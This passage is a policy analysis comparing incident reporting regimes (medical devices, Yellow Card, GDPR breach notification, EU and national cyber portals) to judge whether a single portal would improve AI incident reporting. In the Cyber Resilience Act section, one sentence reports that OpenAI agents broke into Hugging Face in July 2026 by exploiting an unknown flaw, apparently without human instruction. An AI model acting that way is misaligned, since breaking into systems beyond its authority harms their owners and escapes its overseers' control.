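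Duplicate reports stay separate when databases are combined. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same device failure, the device files contain four event records, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*.

Medical device reporting also shows the risk of making reports too easy to file. For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. It ended that programme in 2019 but continued to allow summary reports under exemptions it never made public, according to Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*. Kenner describes a study in *The BMJ* that found 57 per cent of the summary reports identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11 per cent were wrongly listed as covering only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the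 count. The reports were poor because manufacturers had to supply so little information, and a single portal with the same lax rules would have received the same poor reports.

### The UK's widening Yellow Card scheme

The UK's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964 by collecting reports of suspected reactions to medicines. It now also covers medical devices, defective or fake medicines and e-cigarettes. All reports go through a single entry point to one regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. A nurse who isn't sure whether a pump or the drug inside it harmed a patient can report to the same authority either way. AI incidents often involve similar doubts about which product failed.

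Published completeness figures don't isolate the effect of this extension. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) covered the scheme's reports from 2014 to 2023, but only those on drug reactions.

*Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* covers the same decade and suggests that completeness depends heavily on who files the report. In the UK, the average completeness score was 80 per cent for consumers' reports, 82 per cent for health professionals' and 69 per cent for drug companies'. In Canada, it was 82 per cent for both consumers' and professionals' reports and 57 per cent for companies'.

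Company reports may lack details because companies often report what someone else has told them and can't obtain the rest. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since companies have more staff and training for this work than patients do. AI providers will have the same difficulty obtaining details when a customer reports harm and then stops answering questions. A portal could help by letting the customer add facts directly to the provider's report.

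### How strong is the evidence?

Each of these reforms changed more than the reporting channel. England's gradual switch offers the best chance of a cleaner estimate of the channel's effect, because some trusts moved long before others under the same national rules. Researchers could compare early and late movers using the monthly counts NHS England has published for individual trusts, but they would first have to account for double recording and for trusts that merged in the meantime.

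| Case | What merged | Reports afterwards | Quality afterwards | Strength as evidence on merging channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EudraVigilance | Companies' separate filings, into a single entry point | Serious reports up 18% on the earlier average; non-serious reports up more than fivefold | New duplicates; effect on completeness unclear | Moderate for serious reports; weak for the total, because the reporting duty also changed |
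| LFPSE | The NRLS, with StEIS to follow | Up 22%, roughly in line with earlier growth | Much faster, with more missing dates and codes | Weak to moderate, because the form, definitions and mix of organisations also changed |
| AEMS | Databases and public display, with company filing routes largely separate | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Very weak, because it barely changes how companies report |
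| Yellow Card | Several product types, under one regulator | No estimate of the extension's effect | Completeness figures cover drug reactions only | Weak; mainly useful as a design example |

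## What have breach notification laws done to the number and quality of reports?

Data breach notification resembles AI incident reporting more closely than drug safety reporting does. A firm must report its own failure, often within days, to an authority that can fine it for what the report reveals. After the GDPR introduced or widened this duty in May 2018, reports more than doubled within two years in countries that kept good records, although nobody had merged any reporting channels. But the British regulator found that most of the new reports required no action, and reporting rates differ widely between countries under the same law.

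### From discovery to final report

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The definition covers both the theft of a hospital's entire database and a single letter put in the wrong envelope.

The organisation that controls the data (the "controller") has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority after becoming aware of a breach. European regulators take awareness to mean reasonable certainty, so a firm can briefly check a suspicion before the 72 hours begin. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that a contractor holding the data must tell the controller about every breach, whatever the risk.

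The controller then assesses the risk the breach poses to the people whose data it involves. It must record every breach internally, notify the authority unless a risk to people's rights and freedoms is unlikely, and tell the people affected if the risk is likely to be high. The notice to the authority describes what happened, roughly how many people and records the breach affected, the likely consequences and the controller's response.

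The GDPR lets a controller that lacks some of the required facts send them later, in stages, and unlike NIS2 it sets no deadline for a final report. An authority that judged completeness by first notices alone would therefore give lower scores to firms that file early.

### Reports before and after May 2018

The data protection authorities of the United Kingdom, Ireland and the Netherlands all published counts of breach reports from before the GDPR. At that time, most British organisations had no legal duty to report, Irish ones had a voluntary code, and Dutch ones had been under a national duty since 2016, with a somewhat higher threshold than the GDPR's.

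| Country | Before the GDPR | After it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 3,300 in the year from April 2017 | About 14,000 from 25 May 2018 to 1 May 2019 |
| Ireland (valid notifications only) | About 2,800 in 2017 | About 4,700 in 2018 and 6,100 in 2019 |
| Netherlands | About 10,000 in 2017 | About 20,900 in 2018 and 27,000 in 2019 |

Reports rose most in the United Kingdom, to about four and a half times the earlier monthly rate, as one would expect where the duty was newest. The Dutch figures are harder to explain by the law alone. Reports there had already grown by about 70 per cent between 2016 and 2017, while the duty stayed the same, and then doubled when the GDPR changed the duty only moderately. Probably organisations were still learning that the duty existed, and many more learned of it through the publicity around the GDPR.

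Notification numbers have also changed more recently while the GDPR stayed the same. According to DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026), notifications across the countries the law firm surveys rose by 22 per cent in a year to about 162,000, after several years of little change. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) adds that the daily average exceeded 400 for the first time. More cyberattacks could explain the rise, and so could newer cybersecurity laws that have made firms more used to reporting, but the totals don't distinguish between these causes.

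### Same law, very different numbers

The GDPR applies directly, with the same wording, in every EU country. Yet an earlier edition of DLA Piper's survey counted about 40,600 notifications in the Netherlands between May 2018 and late January 2020, and about 1,900 in Italy. The Netherlands has less than a third of Italy's population, so its rate per person was about 75 times Italy's.

It is hard to believe that Dutch organisations lose personal data 75 times as often as Italian ones. Most of the gap must come from differences in what organisations recognise as a breach, what their authority has told them to report and what they expect to happen if they don't report. The Dutch had also had more than two years of practice under their own law before the GDPR took effect. Some of the gap may be real, since Dutch organisations may keep more of their records in digital form, and firms that monitor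 their systems well may detect more breaches.

The comparison shows that reporting depends heavily on national habits even when countries share the same legal text. It doesn't show which of these factors matters most, or that the Dutch system works better. Dutch organisations may be reporting thousands of misdirected letters, and Italian ones may be hiding serious thefts. A shared form probably wouldn't reduce these national differences, so use of an EU-wide AI portal is likely to vary greatly between countries unless national authorities also agree on guidance and enforcement.

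### What organisations keep to themselves

The UK government regularly surveys organisations about cyber breaches, including those they never reported. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) covers 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. In the previous year, 43 per cent of the businesses and 28 per cent of the charities had noticed a breach or attack. Only 40 per cent of those businesses and 36 per cent of those charities had reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation.

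Most outside reports did not go to a regulator. Among businesses that had told someone other than an IT provider, 26 per cent had told their bank or card company and 2 per cent had told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection authority. Among charities, the ICO's share was 16 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, but the 16 per cent figure is based on only 91 charities.

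The other 60 per cent of businesses did not necessarily break the law. Half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing, and the median cost of the worst event was zero. Many of these events will not have exposed any personal data. The survey therefore measures how rarely firms tell outsiders about cyber incidents in general, not underreporting under the GDPR.

Its figures on why businesses did not report breaches are more useful for judging a portal. Of the businesses that did not report externally, 72 per cent said the breach was not significant enough, 10 per cent didn't know whom to tell and 5 per cent thought reporting would make no difference. If a portal got every business that didn't know whom to tell to report, external reporting would rise from 40 to 46 per cent, because those businesses are 10 per cent of the 60 per cent that did not report. For charities, the same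 calculation gives an increase from 36 to about 40 per cent.

Those estimates are optimistic for that group, but some of the 72 per cent may have misjudged what counts as significant. Interviewees often used informal definitions of a reportable incident, and one small charity that had paid a fraudulent invoice hadn't realised it had to report anything. Only 32 per cent of businesses had guidance on when to report externally. A portal that explained the reporting threshold well might therefore receive more reports than one that only accepted them.

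Among large businesses, 76 per cent have a formal incident response plan, compared with 21 per cent of businesses with the fewest employees. Firms that build AI systems will often be large, but many of the firms that use them will be among the smallest.

### Trivial reports

Some British organisations have also reported too much. In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at the ICO, said its helpline was taking about 500 calls a week about breaches. In about a third of those calls, the caller decided after talking to staff that the incident didn't need reporting. He said some organisations over-reported because they wanted to appear transparent or believed they had to report everything. He also said some notices were incomplete.

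According to the ICO's figures for the GDPR's first year, about 82 per cent of the roughly 12,000 reports it had closed required no action from the organisation, and fewer than 0.5 per cent led to an improvement plan or a fine. In Ireland, about half of the notifications in 2024 concerned correspondence sent to the wrong recipient.

A report can be useful even if it leads to no action. The organisation may have already fixed the problem, or the authority may learn that one email program keeps suggesting the wrong address. But authorities spent a lot of staff time on a large number of reports, few of which needed a response. Defensive reporting is probably one reason there were so many.

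Helpline staff discussed the facts with callers and stopped unnecessary reports before anyone wrote them, which would be difficult with a web form. If an AI authority replaced its telephone line with a portal to save money, it might well receive more reports and worse ones.

Some organisations can report too much while others report too little. For example, a bank with a compliance department may report an email sent to the wrong person, while a small charity may not know that it has to report breaches. An average reporting rate would hide both problems.

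### Have notification laws reduced harm?

The best-known evidence on this comes from the United States, where California's breach disclosure law took effect in 2003 and other states followed at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used this staggered adoption as a natural experiment. They took identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and compared how the numbers changed in states that had adopted a law with how they changed elsewhere. In simplified form:

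identity theft in a state and period = effect of the law + the state's usual level + the national level in that period + other measured differences + chance

The second term removes lasting differences between states, such as differences in crime rates. The third removes nationwide changes, such as a new type of fraud. On this basis, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

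The estimate has several weaknesses. Many victims never complain to the commission, and many don't know how the thief obtained their details. A disclosure law may also make people more likely to complain, which would hide part of its benefit. States might have adopted their laws while other things, such as local policing, were changing. If a law's effect grows over time, comparing late adopters with early ones can distort the estimated average effect.

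Even if the result is correct, it is weak evidence about reports to regulators. The state laws mainly required firms to tell the people whose data had leaked, who could then watch their accounts or freeze their credit. Firms may also have improved their security to avoid sending such letters, and the effects of the two responses can't be separated in the data. An AI portal that sent reports only to authorities would give the people affected, such as a patient whom a triage tool ranked too low, nothing to act on.

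### Duplicate duties in the United States

American firms that suffer a cyberattack may have to report it to several federal agencies as well as to the states. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies, and another seven that had been proposed.

The department recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a model timetable and a model form that agencies should adopt wherever practicable. It asked the government only to assess whether to create a shared portal or improve the existing channels. Standardizing the requirements first makes sense, because a portal that had to accommodate dozens of definitions would mostly link to different sets of questions.

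The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) created the main new federal reporting duty. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Congress wrote both deadlines into the statute, so CISA can't change them by regulation (Byte Back, 2026). CISA has more freedom to decide who must report and what counts as an incident.

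Those choices have delayed the final rule, which was due in autumn 2025 according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Commenters objected that the draft covered too many companies, would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents and did little to reduce overlap with other duties. CISA held more public meetings in 2026 and then aimed to finish the rule in September, but it had not done so when Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) appeared that month.

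CIRCIA includes an exception to reduce duplicate reporting. A firm need not report to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, provided that the two agencies have an agreement to share it. California's SB 53 has a similar exception but doesn't require a sharing agreement.

The exception may help nobody at first. Covington, a law firm, points out that the proposed rule named no existing requirement that would qualify. Firms in various sectors asked CISA to recognise federal rules on health data and disclosure to investors, but the agency did not promise to revisit its standard. Until agencies sign agreements, CIRCIA will add one more report to those firms already file.

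This suggests that if an AI law makes an exception for equivalent reports, it needs a list of the laws that qualify and working data links between agencies on the day the new reporting duty starts.

### A higher threshold and a longer deadline

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's duty to report breaches, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and cybersecurity law. Controllers would notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

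The proposal would raise the risk threshold for reporting a breach and make not reporting the default. Controllers must currently report a breach unless it is unlikely to result in a risk, whereas under the proposal they would report only if a high risk is likely (LexBlog, 2025). A controller that can't tell how serious a breach is should report it under the current rule, but could reasonably decide not to under the proposed one. This uncertainty is common in the first days after a breach, and will be at least as common after an AI incident.

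The number of reports would almost certainly fall, as Taylor Wessing expects. The effect on quality would depend on how honestly firms grade their breaches. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Breaches | Reports under the present rule | Reports under the high-risk rule | The same, if firms play down some serious breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Some risk | 400 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
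| Risk unlikely | 500 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | 130 | 110 |
| High-risk share of the total | 10% | 24% | 62% | 55% |

In the last two columns, the authority receives far fewer reports and a much larger share of them are serious, so its staff would probably think that quality had improved. In the last column, however, the authority has also lost a quarter of the serious reports it used to receive, and it could not see that loss in its own statistics.

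The proposal would give firms a new reason to understate how serious a breach is. At present, a controller can report a moderate breach to the authority without telling its customers. The proposal would align the two thresholds, so a firm that had to report a breach to the authority would usually have to write to every customer too. In terms of Laube and Böhme's model of breach reporting, this would lower the administrative cost of a report but raise the cost of the resulting publicity.

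Authorities would also miss patterns. Suppose the same AI scheduling tool exposes a few patients' names at each of 40 hospitals, and no single leak poses a high risk. Each hospital would still have to document its own leak, but none would have to tell the authority, so the pattern would stay hidden until someone asked for the records.

The data protection authorities nevertheless support the change. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in February 2026. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement, they expect a significantly lighter burden for organisations with no effect on the protection of personal data. The opinion itself seems a little more guarded. According to datenschutz notizen's *Digital Omnibus Part 2*, the authorities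 expect no substantial effect on that protection.

Their support deserves weight because regulators rarely volunteer to receive less information, and these regulators know what the current reports contain. But they also have an interest in a smaller workload, and an authority can't easily judge the value of warnings it has never had the staff to analyse.

The EU regulators had two reservations about the details, according to Inside Privacy's *EU regulators issue opinion on revisions of GDPR and other data laws*. They opposed letting the Commission revise the standard notification template and the list of high-risk circumstances that the Board would draw up, and they wanted deadlines under other laws to move closer together.

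Without that second step, the extra day helps less than it appears to. A hospital that suffers a significant cyberattack would still have to send a warning within 24 hours under NIS2. Taylor Wessing notes that financial firms have as little as four hours to report an IT incident once they classify it as major. Such firms must assemble a response team at once, whatever the GDPR deadline is. The longer deadline could still make their data protection notice more complete, since they would have another day to find out whose records had leaked.

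Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, hesitated more over the deadline than over the threshold. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, explains that earlier drafts had accepted the high-risk threshold but kept the 72-hour deadline so that authorities would hear quickly about leaks of highly sensitive data. The presidency then switched to 96 hours because several governments wanted more simplification. Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from later that month, added a list of circumstances in which a breach does not pose a high risk. This list could serve some of the same purpose as the ICO's helpline, at least in ordinary cases.

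According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the position the Council adopted in October keeps the 96-hour deadline but replaces the Commission's single European entry point with national ones. None of this is law yet. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably not settle its own position until February 2027.

The timetable could also make the portal's effect hard to measure. Taylor Wessing says that, under the Commission's proposal, the new GDPR rules would start only when the single entry point was running. The new threshold would then reduce notifications just as the portal opened, much as a new duty increased Europe's drug reaction reports in the week its database changed. Authorities could avoid confusing the two effects by grading the reports they receive now as high-risk or not, then comparing the number of high-risk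 reports before and after the rules change.

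## Do single portals for cyber incidents work, and why do EU governments oppose a European one?

Portals for cyber incidents show that one online form can deliver a report to authorities in many countries, but they are much weaker evidence on whether firms then report more. The EU's newest portal opened in September 2026, the same day the reporting duty it serves took effect, so there is no earlier reporting rate to compare with. The European Commission had also proposed a bigger portal for several laws at once. Six governments that represent almost two thirds of the EU's population opposed it, largely because they want a firm under attack to deal with its national response team. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, chose national entry points instead.

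### The Cyber Resilience Act platform

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, built the Single Reporting Platform for the Cyber Resilience Act. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* lists two groups that must use it to report: manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems, and open-source software stewards, such as foundations that maintain widely used free software. Stewards must report to the extent that they help develop such products.

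Both groups report actively exploited vulnerabilities (flaws that a malicious actor is known to be using) and incidents that severely affect a product's security.

To file, a user logs in, selects a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually the one in the country where the company has its main establishment, and completes the form. That team passes the report without delay to the teams in other EU countries where the product is available, and ENISA receives it at the same time. The national teams share some of the information with the market surveillance authorities that enforce product rules. A German company that sells smart locks across the EU therefore files once, and response teams in all 27 countries can learn of the problem.

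The information arrives in three stages:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event;
- a notification within 72 hours, with general information and an initial assessment;
- a final report, due within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability.

The rule for vulnerabilities sets no fixed date for the final report. If a flaw takes a year to fix, that report may arrive more than a year after the early warning. An AI authority could face the same delay, because a developer may need months to find out why a model misbehaved and longer to correct it.

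A report about an unfixed flaw can also help an attacker who gets hold of it. The Act therefore lets the response team that first receives a report delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances, particularly if the manufacturer asks and there are good security reasons. A separate EU regulation sets the conditions. A portal could lose reports if manufacturers fear wider sharing, and this rule addresses that fear directly. AI developers might want similar protection when they report a technique that defeats a model's safeguards.

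The platform combines reporting across countries, but not across laws. Suppose a hacker breaks into a talking toy and steals recordings of children. The manufacturer can alert every relevant response team through the platform, but must still notify the data protection authority separately. If the toy gives a child dangerous advice without having been hacked, the incident probably doesn't belong on the platform.

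It will be unclear whether some AI incidents must be reported. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Had this happened after 11 September, the maker of the flawed software might have had to report it. But the duty applies only if a "malicious actor" exploited the flaw, and it isn't obvious that an agent acting without human instruction is one.

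Anyone may also use the platform voluntarily, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page. OpenSSF's *Updates from Europe* (2026) reports that ENISA had published the list of data fields by early June, so companies had some time to prepare.

The portal has operated for less than three months, which is too short to show whether manufacturers comply. A later count of reports won't show the portal's effect either, because the duty to report began on the day the portal opened. ENISA could still estimate what share of exploited vulnerabilities manufacturers report, and such an estimate is rarely possible for AI incidents. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. ENISA could take the new entries that affect products sold in Europe and check how many of them manufacturers had reported.

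### Portals in individual countries

Luxembourg has one of the more ambitious national systems. Its regulator for most NIS2 sectors, the Institut Luxembourgeois de Régulation (ILR), runs SERIMA, an open-source platform that can handle reports for several regulators and under several laws. In March 2026 the platform took reports under the EU's older network security directive and its telecoms code. Luxembourg planned to add reports under NIS2, the GDPR and the law on the resilience of critical entities, according to the government comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working document from that month. Luxembourg still doesn't have a single channel, because its financial regulator has its own tool for IT incidents.

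The ILR learned from running SERIMA that reports can reach the wrong authority if a firm enters wrong information or the system is badly configured, and it urged ENISA to plan for both. Firms can also choose the wrong authority when channels are separate, but a configuration error in a portal could misdirect every report of a certain kind. If the manufacturer of a triage tool answered one question about medical devices incorrectly, its report of a death might still be with the wrong regulator when the deadline passed.

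Denmark has let companies report data breaches and several kinds of security incident through its business portal, Virk, since 2018. In the edition of DLA Piper's survey that found the large gap between the Netherlands and Italy, Denmark ranked third in data breach reports per person, behind the Netherlands and Ireland. Organisations in those two countries notified the data protection authority through its own form, so a country can have a high reporting rate without a joint portal. The ranking can't show whether Denmark would have had fewer reports without Virk.

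Australia's "single reporting portal", on cyber.gov.au, mostly explains which duties apply and links to the relevant forms, so it is closer to an information point than to a single entry point. The same website hosts ReportCyber, where individuals and businesses filed about 87,400 cybercrime reports in the financial year 2023–24 and 84,700 in 2024–25. People do use the service, but these totals include many frauds against individuals and are weak evidence of whether companies fulfil their legal reporting duties.

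China opened a national reporting service under the number 12387 when new rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. People can report by telephone, website, WeChat, email or fax, so they can still report if the website fails. The rules require operators of critical infrastructure to report relatively serious incidents within one hour and most other network operators to do so within four. Critical infrastructure operators must notify both their sector's supervisor and the police, so they still report to more than one authority despite the common number.

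The Chinese rules also allow lighter penalties, or none, for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly. That incentive could increase reporting through any channel. Because the same reform introduced both the incentive and the reporting number, a rise in reports after November 2025 couldn't be attributed to the number alone.

### What the Commission proposed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, that ENISA run one portal for incident reports under several EU laws. The package would also narrow the GDPR's duty to notify breaches. The portal would cover NIS2, the GDPR, DORA (the law on IT risks in finance), the law on critical entities and the rules on digital identity services, with room for sector rules on electricity and aviation. The proposal did not include reports under the AI Act.

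European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* gives the guiding principle as "report once, share many". ENISA would act as a technical operator. In Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm explains that ENISA would make an initial check of each NIS2 notification and forward it to the national response team or authority. The events that trigger a NIS2 report, its contents and its deadlines would stay the same. Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that the same is true of the other laws. (The longer GDPR deadline comes from a different part of the package.)

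Whether firms would report only once depends on how much the forms overlap. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* expects firms to reuse one notification to fulfil several duties, which should lower their costs. Reuse works well for the date of an attack or the name of a contact person, but less well for facts that only one authority needs. Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting* asks in its title whether the plan is really "report once, share many". Financial firms also warned that the portal might not simplify their obligations, according to *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*.

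The Commission set out more of the design in February 2026, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A firm could log in with a digital identity wallet, file in stages and return to add information. The portal would need translation tools and could connect to national platforms such as SERIMA. National authorities could still assign case numbers and offer help after receiving a report.

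ENISA would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to build the portal, and would have to pilot it separately for each law. The Commission would then assess whether it worked reliably and kept reports confidential. The duty to use the portal would normally start after the same 18 months, or after up to 24 months if the assessment found problems. The schedule is tight because a pilot that ended in month 17 would leave ENISA only weeks to fix any problems.

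If the law entered into force in September 2027, the portal would open in March 2029 at the earliest. Providers of stand-alone high-risk AI systems are expected to have to report serious incidents from December 2027, so they would use other channels for more than a year even if legislators added the AI Act to the portal. That would be inconvenient for providers, but it would give researchers figures from before reporting moved to the portal.

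### The case of the six governments

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections in an informal position paper dated 5 March, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Together they can block a law of this kind in the Council, which takes four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. These six represent about 64 per cent.

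The six governments mainly fear that moving reports to the EU level would undermine the trust that national response teams have spent years building with firms, especially small and medium-sized ones. Cyberattacks are sensitive, and firms that report them often need help. National teams know the sectors in their own country, and they can advise a firm and guide it through the notification. The governments add that a new system could slow the response to an attack.

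The British data breach helpline gives this some support, because its staff settled many doubtful cases in conversation. But a firm can submit a form to ENISA and still telephone its national team. The portal would do harm if it replaced that call, or if the team learned of the attack later than it does now. The paper gives no figures on how many firms might stop reporting.

The argument is also weaker for most AI incidents. A company hit by a cyberattack is a victim and wants help, whereas a provider whose recruitment software has rejected women for a year is reporting its own failure to a regulator. The national authorities for high-risk AI have had little time to earn anyone's trust. A hospital attacked through an AI tool, however, would have good reason to call the response team first.

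The governments also argue that most firms operate in only one or a few countries, so an EU portal would complicate reporting for the majority without simplifying cross-border notification. This is a good reason to doubt that the portal needs to be European, but it doesn't justify keeping separate channels within a country, since a national portal could combine a hospital's reports on one leak just as well as a European one.

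### One large target or 27 smaller ones

The Commission found the security objection easiest to answer, though it did not answer it completely. The six governments warn that collecting incident reports from 27 countries in one place would create a very significant risk to national security, because an attacker could learn the weaknesses of hospitals, power companies and ministries all at once. A failure of the portal would also interrupt reporting in every country.

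If every portal has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, and reports are spread evenly across countries, a single EU portal would have a 2 per cent chance of leaking all the reports. With 27 national portals that leak independently, the chance of at least one leak would be 42 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁷), but each leak would expose only about 4 per cent of the reports. The expected share exposed is 2 per cent in both cases.

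The choice therefore depends on facts this calculation omits. A central portal is riskier if it attracts more capable attackers, or if leaking every country's reports at once does more than 27 times the damage of leaking one country's. Both conditions seem plausible for state-sponsored spying. National portals are riskier if some countries protect theirs poorly and an attacker can choose the weakest.

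The Commission replied that the portal need not store reports centrally. In February 2026, ENISA presented possible designs, based on a case study from Poland, at a technical workshop attended by over 150 participants from member states. In one design, the portal would forward reports to the national authorities, which would store them. This would greatly reduce what an attacker could steal in a single break-in, but an attacker who controlled the portal might still read new reports as they passed through and could still take the portal offline.

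Decentralised storage also conflicts with sharing reports, a problem that Luxembourg's financial regulator noticed. If a report stays on a server in Luxembourg, it isn't clear how the EU's financial supervisors, or another affected country, would see it. Either ENISA would have to fetch the report and so hold a copy, or Luxembourg would have to send it, as it does now.

The proposal made ENISA responsible for the platform's security, but reports would travel between ENISA's system and national ones. The ILR doubted that one agency could be responsible for the reports' security throughout, and asked for a risk assessment and a clear division of roles.

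Luxembourg nevertheless welcomed the European portal, provided that it worked with national tools and didn't change how authorities received and followed up reports. Luxembourg's financial regulator expected firms to log in to the familiar national tool, pass briefly through the EU portal's screens and return. Many firms would then hardly notice the portal, which would protect existing relationships but also limit any increase in reporting.

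CENTR, the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, also argued against an EU-level portal. Its members run domains such as .de and .fr, so they are subject to NIS2 themselves.

### Which option costs less?

The Commission estimated that ENISA would need €6 million to develop the portal, €500,000 for each law added later, and the equivalent of eight full-time staff to maintain it. It based these figures on its experience with the Cyber Resilience Act platform. A national platform for two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million to set up, or more for complex designs, and would need two to four staff. As a rough comparison, 27 national platforms would cost between €4.05 million and €40.5 million to set up, or more for complex designs, and would need 54 to 108 staff.

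| | One EU portal | 27 national platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | €6 million, plus €500,000 for each added law | About €4 million to €40 million |
| Maintenance staff | 8 | 54 to 108 |
| Laws covered | At least five | Two or three |

The central option looks cheaper to run and is probably cheaper to build. But the estimates come from the institution that proposed it, and the EU figures cover only ENISA's costs, not what national authorities would spend connecting their own systems. Countries that already have a platform have also spent much of the money, so the national alternative would cost less than building 27 platforms from nothing. The sums are small for the EU, and a portal that cost a few million euros more would be worth it if it received reports on deaths that would otherwise go unreported.

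Nobody estimated that benefit properly. The presidency of the Council of the EU, which chairs the governments' negotiations, wrote in its June note on the Digital Omnibus that the lack of an impact assessment had made the whole proposal harder to examine. The governments and the Commission were therefore arguing about how a portal would affect reporting without a forecast of how many more or fewer reports it would produce.

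### Should the portal include AI incidents?

DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital technology industry, wanted the Commission to go further. Its *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) calls for a "genuinely single entry point" that includes the AI Act and uses the existing Cyber Resilience Act platform. It also calls for one harmonised template and better-aligned deadlines, because current deadlines force companies to file premature updates. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, similarly wants one comprehensive report to serve all the relevant regimes, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

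The ILR also asked for the AI Act to be included. It supervises both cybersecurity and AI products, so it would receive both kinds of report. The Commission estimates that adding the AI Act would cost ENISA about €500,000.

The table shows how much filing each design could save. It assumes that a firm must report an event under the GDPR, NIS2 and the AI Act in every affected country. The counts are upper limits because a firm with offices in several countries usually notifies only one lead authority under the GDPR.

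| | Event in one country | Event in five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | 3 filings | 15 filings |
| National entry points, without the AI Act | 2 | 10 |
| EU portal, without the AI Act | 2 | 6 |
| National entry points, with the AI Act | 1 | 5 |
| EU portal, with the AI Act | 1 | 1 |

Whether the portal covers the AI Act matters to all these firms, but whether it is national or European matters only to those that sell across Europe. AI providers are more likely than hospitals to do so, which makes the six governments' point that most firms operate in only a few countries less convincing for AI.

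National entry points suit developers of the most capable general-purpose models even less. These developers already report to a single EU recipient, the AI Office, so a national portal would add a step. An EU portal would also help them little, unless the same event also involves a data breach or a cyberattack.

One reason for caution is that ENISA and the response teams are experts in security, while AI incidents include wrongful loan rejections and patients whom a tool has ranked too low. The first question on a portal designed for cyberattacks might be which systems the attacker reached, and a hospital reporting a misdiagnosis could reasonably conclude that it had come to the wrong place. Aligning deadlines is also risky. Cybersecurity agencies want a warning within 24 hours because an attack can spread quickly. An AI provider held to the same deadline after a suspected misdiagnosis would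 often have only the suspicion to report.

### What the Council chose

The Council's alternative began with the March paper, which proposed an EU "single information point". ENISA would run this website, which would link to national forms and let visitors browse anonymously. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands then submitted coordinated amendments along these lines.

The paper also called for harmonised rules, but its proposals were more modest than its argument suggests. The governments wanted to map existing duties first, then align deadlines and templates, and harmonise definitions last. The information point they proposed would have made it easier for firms to learn about their duties, but the proposed text left the underlying laws unchanged, so firms would have had just as many duties.

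By June the presidency's draft went further and proposed a national entry point in each country. It listed core and optional tasks for the entry point and let governments adapt the entry point to their own institutions. Countries would try to make their entry points work with each other. ENISA would develop open-source software that any country could use, which should help those without a platform and reduce the cost of 27 separate designs.

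The same draft weakened other parts, replacing a "unified approach" to incident notification with "further harmonisation" and leaving each country in control of what information it shared in cross-border cases and who could see it. A provider might still have to check whether the other affected countries had received enough information. Restricted sharing could also hide an AI fault that appears only once in each of several countries.

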